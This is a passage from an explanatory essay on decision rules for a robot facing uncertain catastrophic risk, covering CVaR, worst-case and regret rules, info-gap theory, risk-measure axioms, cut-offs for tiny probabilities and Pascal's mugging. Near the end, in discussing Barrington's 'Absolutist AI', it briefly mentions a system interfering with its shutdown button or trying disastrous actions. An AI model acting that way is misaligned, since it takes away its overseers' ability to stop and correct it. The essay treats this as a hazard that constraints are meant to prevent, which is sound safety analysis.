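This is the ordinary expected loss with p multiplied by 20, so the break-even point falls from 3.8% to 0.19%, or one in 520. Under Laplace's rule, the robot would need 519 clean crossings before it should cross, compared with 25 under expected value. The designers choose the percentage, here 5%. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary expected loss, and as the percentage shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case.

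*RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, shows why engineers choose a rule between the average and the worst case. For each possible velocity, the planner simulates many futures, averages the progress towards the goal, and subtracts a multiple of the average risk in the most dangerous futures. Averaging risk over all the futures could hide the few in which a gap closes on the robot, and planning for only the worst future would make the decision too sensitive to a single extreme sample.

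### Worst cases and regrets over a set of priors

Under worst-case expected value, the robot crosses only if the top of the interval is below the break-even point of 3.8%.

Many people have a similar dislike of unknown odds. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022) describes a classic experiment in which one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls and another holds an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn whether they have to bet on red or blue, and no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both choices. Farber thinks this preference can be sensible outside the laboratory, because someone who doesn't know the odds may have misunderstood the situation in other ways too.

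The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, object that the rule lets one extreme prior decide, whatever the more moderate ones imply. Crossing has the higher expected value over 81% of the interval from 0 to 4.8%, but the robot still takes the detour. They make a similar objection to the permissive rule, which they call Liberal, because a single prior is enough to make an act acceptable. Under Liberal, a p of 0 makes crossing acceptable and a p of 4.8% makes the detour acceptable, so the programmer needs another rule to choose between them.

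Under minimax regret, the robot picks the action whose worst possible shortfall against the other is smaller. The detour gives up a gain of 10 if p is 0, while crossing is 2.4 worse than the detour if p is 4.8%, so the robot crosses. Over the wider interval, crossing could be 13.6 worse, while the detour still gives up at most 10, so the robot goes round.

When the expected values of both acts are linear in p, the robot should cross under minimax regret if the midpoint of the interval is below the break-even point. The midpoint of 0 to 4.8% is 2.4%, and the midpoint of 0 to 9.1% is 4.5%. These are the Jeffreys and Laplace estimates, so minimax regret leads to the same choices as the two priors that the designers couldn't defend. The designers must also specify whether they are measuring regret over expected values or outcomes. If they use outcomes, crossing has a regret of 250 when the ground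 gives way and the detour has a regret of 10 when the ground holds, so the robot takes the detour however long the record is.

Farber discusses a compromise called α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of an act's worst and best expected values. The robot crosses if the weight on the worst value is below 81% for the narrow interval, or below 42% for the wide one. Equal weights lead to the same choices as minimax regret. The weight reflects how cautious the designers want to be, so data about the ground cannot show which weight is right.

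### Counting the priors that find an act good enough

Robust satisficing takes moderate priors into account as well as extreme ones. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND recommend it for long-term policy, looking for strategies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the rule to approval voting. An act gets one vote for each prior in the set that makes its expected value good enough, and the agent takes the act with the most votes.

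The robot's choice depends on the expected value its owners require. Suppose the designers give equal weight to every probability of catastrophe from 0 to 4.8%. If the owners require an expected value of at least 0, the detour meets that requirement across 100% of the range and crossing meets it across 81%, so the robot takes the detour. If they require at least 1, crossing still meets the requirement across 73% of the range and the detour never does, so the robot crosses.

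An older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, counts only how often each act is best. Over the narrow interval, crossing beats the detour by 81% to 19%. But if the designers list five slightly different tracks across the same ground, each best for a fifth of the figures that favour crossing, each track gets about 16% and the detour wins with 19%. Approval voting avoids this vote splitting if "good enough" is a fixed level. RAND's analysts usually define it by regret instead, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that adding an option can then change which of the existing options wins. They also think a fixed level suits catastrophes better, because a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

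A deeper problem is that counting priors requires weights, and the weights look like probabilities. If they are, the designers can average all the figures from 0 to 4.8% and get 2.4%, the kind of single estimate they were trying to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply, which is that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one prior in the set is correct, and the evidence may not single one out. They are not sure how persuasive this reply is. It seems weak for the crossing, because the ground presumably has some definite chance of giving way. Mogensen and Thorstad add that the method is too new to have a track record, so the case for it depends on whether its principles are convincing.

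### Information-gap theory and its critics

Information-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, also looks for an act that is good enough. It measures how wrong an estimate could be before the act stops being good enough. Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, describes the method, which usually works like this:

1. Start from the best estimate of the unknown quantity and surround it with a series of sets, each containing the one before. A number h, the horizon of uncertainty, measures how far the set extends.
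2. State the worst result that would still be acceptable.
3. Find the largest h at which every possibility in the set still gives an acceptable result. This is the act's robustness. Choose the act with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the designers start from 2.4% and measure h in percentage points:

| Required expected value | Highest acceptable p | Robustness of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 1.5 points |
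| 1 | 3.5% | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.7 points |
| 3.8 | 2.4% | 0 |

If the owners require the full 3.8 that the estimate predicts for crossing, even a tiny error in the wrong direction means that crossing falls short. This is one of Ben-Haim's main arguments against aiming for the best possible result. The detour is worth 0 whatever p is. If the owners require 0, its robustness is therefore unlimited and the robot goes round. If they require 1, the detour fails and the robot crosses.

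Berleant and Anderson (2007) applied the theory to a robot that must decide whether it can pull a loaded cart up a slope. The robot can pull the cart if its own mass times the friction of the surface is greater than the cart's mass times the tangent of the slope's angle. It can only roughly estimate the load, friction and angle from camera images, so the method gives each uncertain quantity a family of possible distributions. If all of these distributions support the same decision, the robot acts on it. If the chance that a decision is right could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and the mission requires 85%, the robot gathers more information. Berleant and Anderson invented the numbers for this example and did not test it on a robot.

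The theory's most persistent critic is the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich. In *Responsible decision-making in the face of severe uncertainty*, he argues that it searches outward from an estimate the agent has no reason to trust. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be little better than a guess, and testing values near it does not show what happens at distant ones. At the crossing, with a requirement of 1, the robustness is 1.1 points whether the designers think p could be as high as 9% or as high as 90%. If they start from Laplace's 4.5%, the robustness drops to 0. Sniedovich also describes the method as maximin applied to a small neighbourhood of the estimate.

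He is openly hostile to the theory on his page and calls it "voodoo", but others took his criticism seriously. He reports that Jim Hall and Hamish Harvey, in a 2009 study of flood defences, added the assumption that values become less likely as they get further from the estimate. That assumption would justify starting from the estimate, but Ben-Haim had said that the theory makes no judgements of likelihood. A report for the UK's Environment Agency repeated the criticism the same year.

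Ben-Haim answers such doubts with "proxy theorems", which give conditions under which the more robust act is also more likely to succeed, even though the agent doesn't know the probabilities. The theorems don't require the sets to shrink to a single estimate. He accepts that the rankings by robustness and by probability of success can differ when the conditions don't hold.

Suppose a northern crossing has an estimated risk of 2% and is acceptable up to 4%, while a southern one has an estimated risk of 3% and is acceptable up to 6%. The southern crossing is more robust, because its estimate can be too low by 3 percentage points, rather than 2, before the risk becomes unacceptable. But if the 2% comes from 5,000 trials and the 3% from 30, the northern crossing is much more likely to be acceptable. The designers therefore have to show that the conditions hold in their own case, which may take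 more knowledge of the ground than 20 crossings can provide.

### Axioms for measuring a robot's risk

Another way to compare rules is to ask what properties any sensible measure of risk should have. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to pay a deposit covering the costs the robot might cause. A risk measure is a formula for the size of the deposit, and they propose six axioms for it:

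1. **Monotonicity:** if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
2. **Translation invariance:** a certain extra cost of 100 adds 100 to the deposit.
3. **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every possible cost doubles the deposit.
4. **Subadditivity:** the deposit for two robots together is no larger than their separate deposits added up.
5. **Comonotone additivity:** if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum, because neither robot offsets the other's bad luck.
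6. **Law invariance:** two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs have the same deposit.

Expected cost, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six. Value at risk, the measure behind a chance constraint, fails subadditivity. Suppose two robots each face an independent 4% chance of loss. Each meets a 5% cap alone, but the pair doesn't, because the chance of losing at least one is 7.8%. Value at risk also doesn't reflect how large the costs beyond its cutoff are. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one plan costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. Value at risk at the 30% level is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot minimizing it would choose the plan that could cost ten billion.

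Adding the variance to the average cost is popular in robotics but satisfies only law invariance. With four equally likely outcomes, a plan with costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.75, while a plan with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.44. A robot that minimized this score would choose the second plan because its costs vary less, even though they are never lower than the first plan's and are sometimes higher.

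Worst-case expected value satisfies the first four axioms, but not necessarily the last two. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that any measure satisfying those four equals a worst-case expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at the crossing, with p at 2.4%, the set covers probabilities from 0 to 48%, and the expected loss at 48% is the 114 in the first table. Choosing CVaR is therefore equivalent to choosing a very wide interval for p. Minimax regret and the permissive rule fall outside the axioms because neither scores an act independently of the alternatives.

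The axioms rule out some measures but don't determine which of the rest to use. Expected cost and the worst case both satisfy the axioms, but they lead to opposite actions when p is 2.4%. Some of the axioms are also open to question. An owner who can afford to lose 250 might be ruined by losing 2,500, and would reasonably want more than ten times the deposit against the larger loss. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity makes sense for low-level control, where a robot may not be able to do its tasks separately. Their example is a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright while looking at a target.

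Majumdar and Pavone also require time consistency for plans with several steps. Suppose tomorrow will be wet or dry with equal probability. A plan costs nothing if tomorrow is dry. If tomorrow is wet, the plan has a one in three chance of costing 20 and a two in three chance of gaining 20. A robot accepts the plan if the average cost in the worst two-thirds of cases is no more than 0. Once the robot knows tomorrow's weather, it will accept the plan either way, because the average will be 0. But tonight the average is 5, so the robot rejects a plan that it is certain to accept in the morning. Majumdar and Pavone recommend avoiding this inconsistency by applying the risk measure one step at a time, working back from the end of the plan, though they admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

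*Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) justifies using CVaR to plan routes over rough ground by citing the first four axioms, which together define a "coherent" measure.

### Experiments with cautious planners

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, compared cautious planning with expected-cost planning in four simulated tasks. The agent is never sure of its exact state and keeps 200 weighted guesses about it. An ordinary planner averages the cost of each step over all the guesses, whereas the cautious version averages it over the worst 10%. They made this change to two existing planners and ran each version 500 times per task. Where the table gives two figures, they are for the two planners:

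| Task | Dangerous encounters per run, expected cost | Dangerous encounters per run, CVaR | Goal reached, expected cost | Goal reached, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating past obstacles | 2.16 and 2.28 | 0.61 and 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Laser tag | 2.38 and 4.03 | 0.14 and 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| Pac-Man | 0.73 and 0.90 | 0.53 and 0.57 | No goal | No goal |
| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.83 and 2.79 | 1.78 and 1.66 | 68% and 64% | 27% and 33% |

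Laser tag shows the largest improvement, partly because an expected-cost planner has no reason to avoid the danger areas. Entering one has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 90, which averages to 0. Pariente and Indelman also tuned every planner's settings to minimize the CVaR cost, which the ordinary planners are not designed to minimize.

In the pushing task, caution reduced collisions but also the number of goals reached. The object has to pass close to the obstacle, and the cautious planners often went a long way round or gave up. Each collision has a 10% chance of incurring a penalty of 50, or 5 on average, so avoiding about one collision per run saved between 5 and 6 units. If nothing else differed, caution would improve the average result only if reaching the goal were worth less than about 13 units with one planner and 18 with the other. Pariente and Indelman regard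 the drop in goals reached as a result of choosing the worst 10%, not as a failure of the planner, and note that intermediate percentages trade collisions against goals reached.

Applying CVaR to what the robot may believe later, a different kind of caution, did better with one of the planners, reaching the goal in 71% of runs and averaging 2.18 collisions. With the other planner, it reached the goal in 59% of runs and averaged 3.60 collisions, both worse than when the robot minimized expected cost.

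The off-road planner in *ProTrav* reached its goal in more than 90% of simulated runs, compared with less than 40% for a baseline, but caution may not explain all of the difference. Some planners average the possible shapes of the terrain and then calculate the danger of that average. If a patch is equally likely to contain a hump or a hole, the average is flat and looks safe. *ProTrav* calculates the danger of each possible shape before averaging, which would also improve a planner that used plain expected cost. It then adds a margin for uncertainty, and the comparison with the baseline doesn't separate the effects of these two steps.

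*Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion* (2025) describes a simulated test in which only the risk measure changed. The robot saves energy by switching sensors off when it can navigate safely without them:

| Cases averaged | Runs that reached the goal | Risk violations | Sensor energy, compared with leaving every sensor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 96.8% | 1.61% | 41% |
| Worst 5% | 98.1% | 0.57% | 44% |
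| Worst 1% | 97.7% | 0.43% | 48% |

Going from the worst 10% to the worst 5% removed about two-thirds of the violations. Going from the worst 5% to the worst 1% removed only a quarter of the remaining violations and increased energy use by more than the first step did.

### When caution is dangerous

The main danger of a cautious rule is that it can keep a robot from acting. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a car designed never to crash would never leave the garage. LaValle's *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* describes a sonar that sometimes misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. The robot's guarantee of safety is false if the designers leave out that possibility, but if they include it, a robot that plans for the worst may treat the sonar as useless because any reading could be wrong.

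Caution can also prevent the robot from learning. Under worst-case expected value, with a prior that counts as one trial, the robot needs 26 clean crossings before it should cross, only six more than it has. It will never make those six because it always takes the detour, which adds nothing to its record of crossings. If p is really 1%, each crossing is worth 7.4 on average, so the robot gives up 740 by taking the detour on 100 trips, almost the value of three robots.

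The detour has been harmless so far, but not crossing can also do harm. Suppose the robot is carrying medicine, and a late delivery means a loss of 1,000. If the robot takes the detour, the delivery is late half the time. If it crosses, the delivery is late only if the ground gives way, but the owners then lose the robot too, for a total loss of 1,250.

Crossing has an expected value of −47 at Laplace's 4.5% and −105 at 9.1%, both better than the detour's −500. Expected value, worst-case expected value, minimax regret and the permissive rule now all select crossing. Maximin still selects the detour, because −1,000 is better than −1,250, and would do so even if the detour were late 99% of the time. CVaR also selects the detour at 4.5%, where its average loss is 1,000 against 1,135 for crossing, but selects crossing at 2.4%. A 1% cap on late deliveries excludes both routes, so the designers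 would have to specify what the robot does when no act qualifies.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, has endorsed limited use of maximin for some catastrophic risks. Farber calls it "a blunt tool", especially where precautions are very expensive. Maximin is easiest to defend when the safe act really is safe and costs little.

### One-off and repeated decisions

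Repetition strengthens the case for expected value if the risk is well known. At a p of exactly 2%, a single crossing fails the CVaR test, with an average loss of 94 in the worst 5% of cases. But 1,000 independent crossings would gain 4,800 on average, and even the worst 5% of such programmes would gain about 2,300. A robot that applied CVaR to each crossing separately would turn down all 1,000, although the programme as a whole passes easily. Fleet designers should therefore apply a cap or a CVaR limit to the whole programme.

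Repeating the crossing does not cancel out an error in the estimate of p. If the designers believe that p is 2% and it is really 5%, each crossing loses 3 on average, and 1,000 crossings lose 3,000. The operators of a fleet can at least notice the early losses and stop, but with a robot that crosses only once, they have no chance to correct the estimate.

| | A safe default exists | Every option is dangerous |
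|---|---|---|
| One-off decision | Worst-case expected value over the set of priors | Expected value, checked at both ends of the interval |
| Repeated decision | Expected value, with a limit on the programme's total losses | Expected value, revised after each loss |

For a one-off crossing with a safe detour, a robot that uses worst-case expected value gives up at most 10, which is a small sacrifice when the estimate of p is poor and the loss is 250. When every option is dangerous, comparing the options at both ends of the interval shows whether the doubt about p matters. In the medicine example it doesn't, because crossing is better at both 0 and 9.1%. If the better option differs between the two ends, minimax regret is a reasonable way to choose, since it measures the harm from crossing and the harm from going round on the same scale.

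## Deciding which small probabilities to ignore

Under Cromwell's rule, designers give every hazard a positive probability unless it is logically impossible. A robot designed like this needs a way to keep remote possibilities from controlling its actions, because two simple decision rules handle them badly.

Suppose the designers forbid any action that might kill someone. Crossing the doubtful ground has a one in 50,000 chance of starting a fatal slide. The detour runs beside a road, where the chance of a fatal collision is one in 500,000. If the robot stands still, there is a one in 50 million chance that its battery will catch fire and kill a hiker. All three probabilities are above zero, so the robot has no permitted action.

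Maximising expected value avoids this paralysis, but a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can then outweigh everything else. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a stranger asks for your wallet, which holds $1, and promises to pay you $1 billion tomorrow. If you think the chance he will pay is above one in a billion, handing it over has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

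A stranger can manipulate the robot with a threat as well as with a promise. Suppose a stranger radios the robot that crossing will set off a device that kills a billion people. If each death counts as a loss of 100,000, the total loss is 100 trillion and the break-even probability is one in 10 trillion. A robot that gives the claim any higher probability should take the detour, and the stranger can always lower the break-even probability by claiming that more people will die.

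One answer is that bigger claims are less believable. If the probability falls more than tenfold whenever the stranger multiplies the stakes by ten, exaggeration weakens the threat. But the designers would have to make sure that the robot's probabilities fall that fast.

### Arguments for a cut-off

A cut-off is a probability below which an agent treats an outcome as impossible. It is less dangerous than a prior of zero because the agent can keep its real estimate in memory and ignore it only when choosing, so new evidence can still raise the estimate.

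The St Petersburg game shows the effect of ignoring small probabilities. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. The chance of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in 10³⁰ counts only the first 99 lengths and values the game at $99.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends cut-offs by arguing that decision-making is a practical activity, and that practical activities need some tolerance for error. A builder who needs a board 10.5 cm wide may accept one that is 2 mm off. Smith argues that every choice likewise has some positive probability below which an agent may ignore outcomes and still decide rationally. He calls such probabilities rationally negligible.

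*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) objects that the cut-off would then need a tolerance of its own. An agent that may ignore probabilities below ε could also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. The builder who allows boards to be 2 mm off can answer that 4 mm is too far. But that answer treats the 2 mm limit as exact. Not every norm needs a tolerance, then, and Smith has to explain why the norm about probability zero does.

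The builder's screws hold equally well anywhere within the 2 mm, but for the robot, the size of a harmless error depends on the stakes. Rounding a risk of one in 10,000 down to zero changes the expected value of crossing by 0.026 if the loss is 250, but by 10 if the loss is 100,000. Smith's principle also allows a different cut-off for each choice. As Wilkinson points out, the cut-off could always be below the probability of the least likely outcome on the list, in which case the agent would ignore nothing.

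In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that people who maximize expected value can needlessly end up, with high probability, poor and close to death. We live only once, so we may never make enough bets for a rare win to repay the losses. Suppose a gamble has a 0.1% chance of winning a million and a 99.9% chance of losing 10, and the alternative is 990 for certain. The gamble has the higher expected value, 990.01, but almost everyone who takes it once will lose 10. Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake.

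Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many agents, so rare successes can make up for the failures. The philosopher Michael Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse agents would want to maximize expected value consistently across a long series of decisions. These replies are strong when the series is long enough. A fleet that makes a million decisions will probably encounter a one-in-a-million outcome at least once, but has only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever encountering a one-in-a-trillion outcome. Monton's argument therefore still applies to a fleet, though only at much lower probabilities than for a single robot.

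### When the evidence is too coarse

Hayley Clatterbuck, who wrote the Rethink Priorities post, separates known small chances from small numbers that mostly express ignorance. She leaves open whether agents may ignore the known ones. Her defence of ignoring small probabilities covers estimates that the evidence is too coarse to support. She argues that if the evidence can't distinguish one in a billion from zero, just as a ruler marked in centimetres can't distinguish 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm, an agent may sometimes treat them as the same.

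Her argument works well against the mugger. A second stranger might appear tomorrow and offer $2 billion, but only to people who still have their wallets. If the chance of this is above one in 2 billion, you should keep your wallet. Nobody can reliably compare two such probabilities, and there are many more possibilities of this kind. The robot could likewise imagine a device that goes off if it takes the detour.

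The same standard would permit far too much risk at the crossing. The chance of 20 clean crossings is 99.998% if p is one in a million and 99.999998% if p is one in a billion, so the two can't be told apart from the record. But the chance is still 98% if p is one in a thousand, which is ten times the break-even probability with a person below the slope. A robot that ignored any probability it couldn't distinguish from zero using its record would ignore more dangers when it had less data. Probability dilution causes the same fault in collision warnings.

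Clatterbuck recognizes this difficulty. Her hardest case is a missile whose chance of stopping a deadly asteroid lies somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. She suggests acting on one of the higher figures, because wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the planet. She thinks ignoring small chances is more acceptable when remote possibilities favor different choices, as when the missile might stop the asteroid but a terrorist might also steal it. On this view, the robot may ignore the stranger's device, but it does not have the same reason to ignore a collapse of the crust, which counts only against crossing.

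### Four objections

Critics object first that any particular cut-off is arbitrary. Monton works backwards from the $50 he would pay to play the St Petersburg game. That price implies a cut-off between one in 1.1 quadrillion and one in 2.3 quadrillion, but it is not an independent reason for setting the cut-off there. Clatterbuck ties the cut-off to the evidence, though she admits that someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is enough.

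A cut-off gives strange results for probabilities close to it. If the cut-off is one in a million, the robot ignores a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people but fully counts a 1.1-in-a-million chance of scratching a wheel. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the corresponding result for good outcomes "threshold timidity" and consider the version for bad outcomes untenable.

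A cut-off can also conflict with dominance. Suppose two tracks each carry a one-in-2-million risk of a slide, which would kill one person on the first track and 1,000 on the second. A robot with a cut-off of one in a million is indifferent between them, although the first is never worse and sometimes better. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that such agents are also indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

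The robot could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but as on the windy ridge, this no longer protects it once the more dangerous route is worth even slightly more. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* reports that tie-breaking still allows more complicated violations of dominance, and that ignoring unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes can make an agent's preferences cyclic.

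Dividing a risk into small enough pieces can put every piece below the cut-off for being ignored. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a drive to the shops with a one in 100,000 chance of an accident. The chance of an accident in any particular inch of the drive is far smaller, so a driver who applied a cut-off to each inch would see no reason to wear a seat belt. At the crossing, a 2.4% risk spread evenly over 30 m of track is about 0.8 in a million per millimetre. A designer could make the same mistake without noticing by listing thousands of failure modes and deleting the unlikely ones.

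Small risks also accumulate when an agent repeats an act. If each crossing has an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of getting through N crossings safely is 0.999999 to the power of N. For a million crossings this is about 37%, which leaves the same 63% chance of at least one disaster as the estimate for Starlink's million manoeuvres:

| Crossings | Chance of at least one disaster |
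|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A million crossings can be worth making despite a 63% chance of at least one disaster. They gain about 10 million in total, and if each disaster is a loss of 100,000, the expected loss is only 100,000. But if each disaster kills 1,000 people, and each death counts as a loss of 100,000, the expected loss is 100 million and the programme is worth about −90 million. A robot that ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 would still make every crossing, because it would ignore the one-in-a-million risk each time and value the crossing at 10.

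The same thing can happen when many agents each act once. Suppose a billion people could each launch a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping an asteroid. If they all launched, the chance of stopping it would be about 63%. But if each person ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody will launch.

### Totals over a lifetime and groups of harm

An obvious fix is to apply the cut-off to the total risk of a whole policy. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, quoted by Rethink Priorities, proposes something similar for the missiles: people should judge their choices together, and none of them should ignore the outcome if its total probability is above the cut-off. Applying the cut-off to the whole policy would require the robot to take the slide into account, because the chance of at least one slide over a million crossings is 63%.

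This repair still lets the robot ignore the mugger. Independent risks add up over many acts, but the risk here is shared, because the stranger either has the device or doesn't. If a million robots hear the same threat, the chance that it is true for any of them is no higher than for one.

For the same reason, the repair misses faults that a whole fleet shares. Suppose a software update has a one in 2 million chance of containing an error that would make each of 10,000 robots kill someone. The lifetime chance of disaster is still one in 2 million, so a cut-off of one in a million would ignore it, even though the disaster would kill 10,000 people. The designers must also decide whose lifetime counts, because a company that applied the cut-off to each fleet separately could meet it by dividing one fleet into ten.

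Another repair groups outcomes by how bad they are. In the version Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, the agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and, for each one, adds up the probability of that outcome and everything worse. It ignores an outcome, except to break ties, only if that total is below the cut-off. Dividing the track into millimetres then makes no difference, because the chance of losing the robot or worse is still 2.4%.

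Catastrophes are the outcomes at the far end of this ranking. Suppose crossing carries a 2.4% chance of losing the robot and an additional 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people. With a cut-off of one in a million, tail discounting removes the deaths from the calculation. In a related version that Kosonen describes, the agent replaces the ignored outcome with the worst outcome likely enough to count, so it would treat the 1,000 deaths as the loss of one robot.

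Designers can reduce this problem by setting a lower probability limit for each more serious level of harm and applying each limit to the policy's total probability of causing that harm over its lifetime. If the limits are inversely proportional to the number of deaths, they come close to a cap on expected deaths. The rule then accounts for severity, as expected value does, but loses much of the simplicity of a single cut-off.

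### Is it worse to ignore small chances?

Beckstead and Thomas argue against cut-offs with a story about the devil. You are dying, and you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems a good trade. He then offers a hundred years, at a probability 0.1% lower in relative terms. After 50,000 such trades, your ticket gives you less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you die that night.

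Each trade looked better than the one before, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must do one of three things:

- It can be reckless, and sometimes prefer an arbitrarily tiny chance of a vast gain to any certain good.
- It can be timid, and sometimes reject a vast increase in the prize because of a tiny fall in its probability.
- It can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

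Cut-offs make a theory timid. To show why timidity is hard to accept, Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of winning a prize that saves 1,000 lives. Changing the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1% seems clearly better. The next version saves 100,000 or 998 lives, and so on. After 1,000 steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and otherwise saves none. If every step is an improvement, the last version must be better than the first, but a timid theory can deny that it is.

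Timid theories can also make a choice depend on events that the choice can't affect. If the world's goodness has an upper limit, the value of helping people here depends on how many good lives have been lived in distant galaxies. With a lower limit, a robot could treat another thousand deaths as unimportant because the universe already contained enough suffering. Wilkinson makes a similar argument about events in ancient Egypt and concludes that "fanaticism", his name for roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, is more plausible than its alternatives. He defends the Egypt argument against other philosophers' objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

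Wilkinson also doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a useful warning to designers who feel that a 1% risk is negligible, but it is much less relevant to a chance of one in 10²¹.

Recklessness also has serious problems, as Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge. A reckless agent values some gambles, such as a version of the St Petersburg game, more than any prize they could yield. It would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find it easier to reject the devil's chain of trades than to accept fanaticism.

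These arguments use prizes that can grow without limit. When the largest possible loss is finite, a robot can ignore some outcomes without changing its decision. If the outcomes it ignores have a total probability of q and the worst of them is a loss of L, ignoring them changes the expected value of crossing by at most about q × L. If crossing otherwise beats the detour by 5 and L is 100,000, q can be up to about one in 20,000. If L is 100 million, the limit is about one in 20 million.

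This gives designers a reason for a particular cut-off, and the cut-off applies to the total risk, so splitting a risk into smaller ones doesn't get around it. But the cut-off doesn't justify ignoring the mugger. A threat to kill all 8 billion people on Earth would lower it to about one in 160 trillion, and few people could justify giving the threat a probability below that. The better reason for ignoring him is that equally unsupported stories would justify doing the opposite of what he demands.

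### A cut-off based on the agent's own reliability

In the preprint *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that AI agents ignore any hypothesis less likely than a breakdown of their own reasoning or perception. Such a breakdown could come from a hardware fault, corrupted software or deliberate deception. Razdan suggests that its probability might be one in 10 billion or less for a well-designed system. Razdan argues that a breakdown can explain the same observations as any less likely hypothesis, so no evidence could make that hypothesis more probable than a breakdown.

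This follows only if a breakdown explains the evidence as well as the ignored hypothesis does. If the hypothesis explains it better, each new piece of evidence makes the hypothesis more probable relative to a breakdown.

Suppose a survey leaves a one in a trillion chance of a hole, and the chance of a breakdown is one in 10 billion. Before any radar alarm, the hole is 100 times less likely than the breakdown. If a breakdown would set off the alarm as often as a hole does, the likelihood ratio is 1, so no number of alarms changes the odds.

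But suppose a broken radar raises alarms at random, half the time. A hole sets off the alarm 95% of the time, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a hole against a breakdown by 1.9. After eight alarms in a row, a hole is more likely than a breakdown. After 13, it is also more likely than a run of false alarms over solid ground, and its probability is about 82%. A broken radar could produce any series of readings, so it is less likely than a hole to produce this one.

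Razdan could consider only breakdowns that raise an alarm every time. But if one breakdown in 1,000 is of this kind, the prior probability of such a breakdown is one in 10 trillion, already lower than that of the hole.

The proposal also has a practical fault, because a less reliable robot would ignore more dangers. If its perception failed once in 1,000 decisions, it would disregard a one in 2,000 chance of killing someone, even though that is five times the break-even probability when a person is below the slope. Razdan suggests designers could raise the cut-off "for additional safety margins". That might protect the robot from muggers, but it would also make it ignore more real hazards.

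In a brief reply to the worry about rare disasters such as a nuclear meltdown, Razdan argues that most are far more likely than a breakdown of the agent, and that specialists can use separate safety analyses for the rest. The first claim depends on the agent being extremely reliable, and the preprint reports no tests of such an agent. The second leaves the hardest cases to a method that doesn't use his cut-off.

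### Absolute constraints need a threshold too

Designers may want some constraints that no gain can override, and *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for building them into AI systems. A system that concludes it should kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be doing what its designers would want. Constraints could also stop a system from interfering with its shutdown button or trying a disastrous action just to learn what happens.

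Barrington recognizes that these constraints need a threshold. Forbidding only actions certain to cause death would allow enormous risks, while forbidding every risk would bring back the paralysis described at the start of this section. He has the agent calculate how serious a violation it should expect on average, then round that figure to the nearest multiple of some number. If the result is zero, the agent decides by ordinary expected value.

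Suppose the threshold is 0.001 expected deaths. The constraint then treats a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person as zero, so the robot may weigh that risk against the gain. The same risk of killing 1,000 people is an expected 0.001 deaths, so the constraint applies. This improves on a fixed probability cut-off, but it makes the system more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. If the robot assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the claim that crossing will kill all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths is 8, and the constraint forbids crossing whatever the robot would gain.

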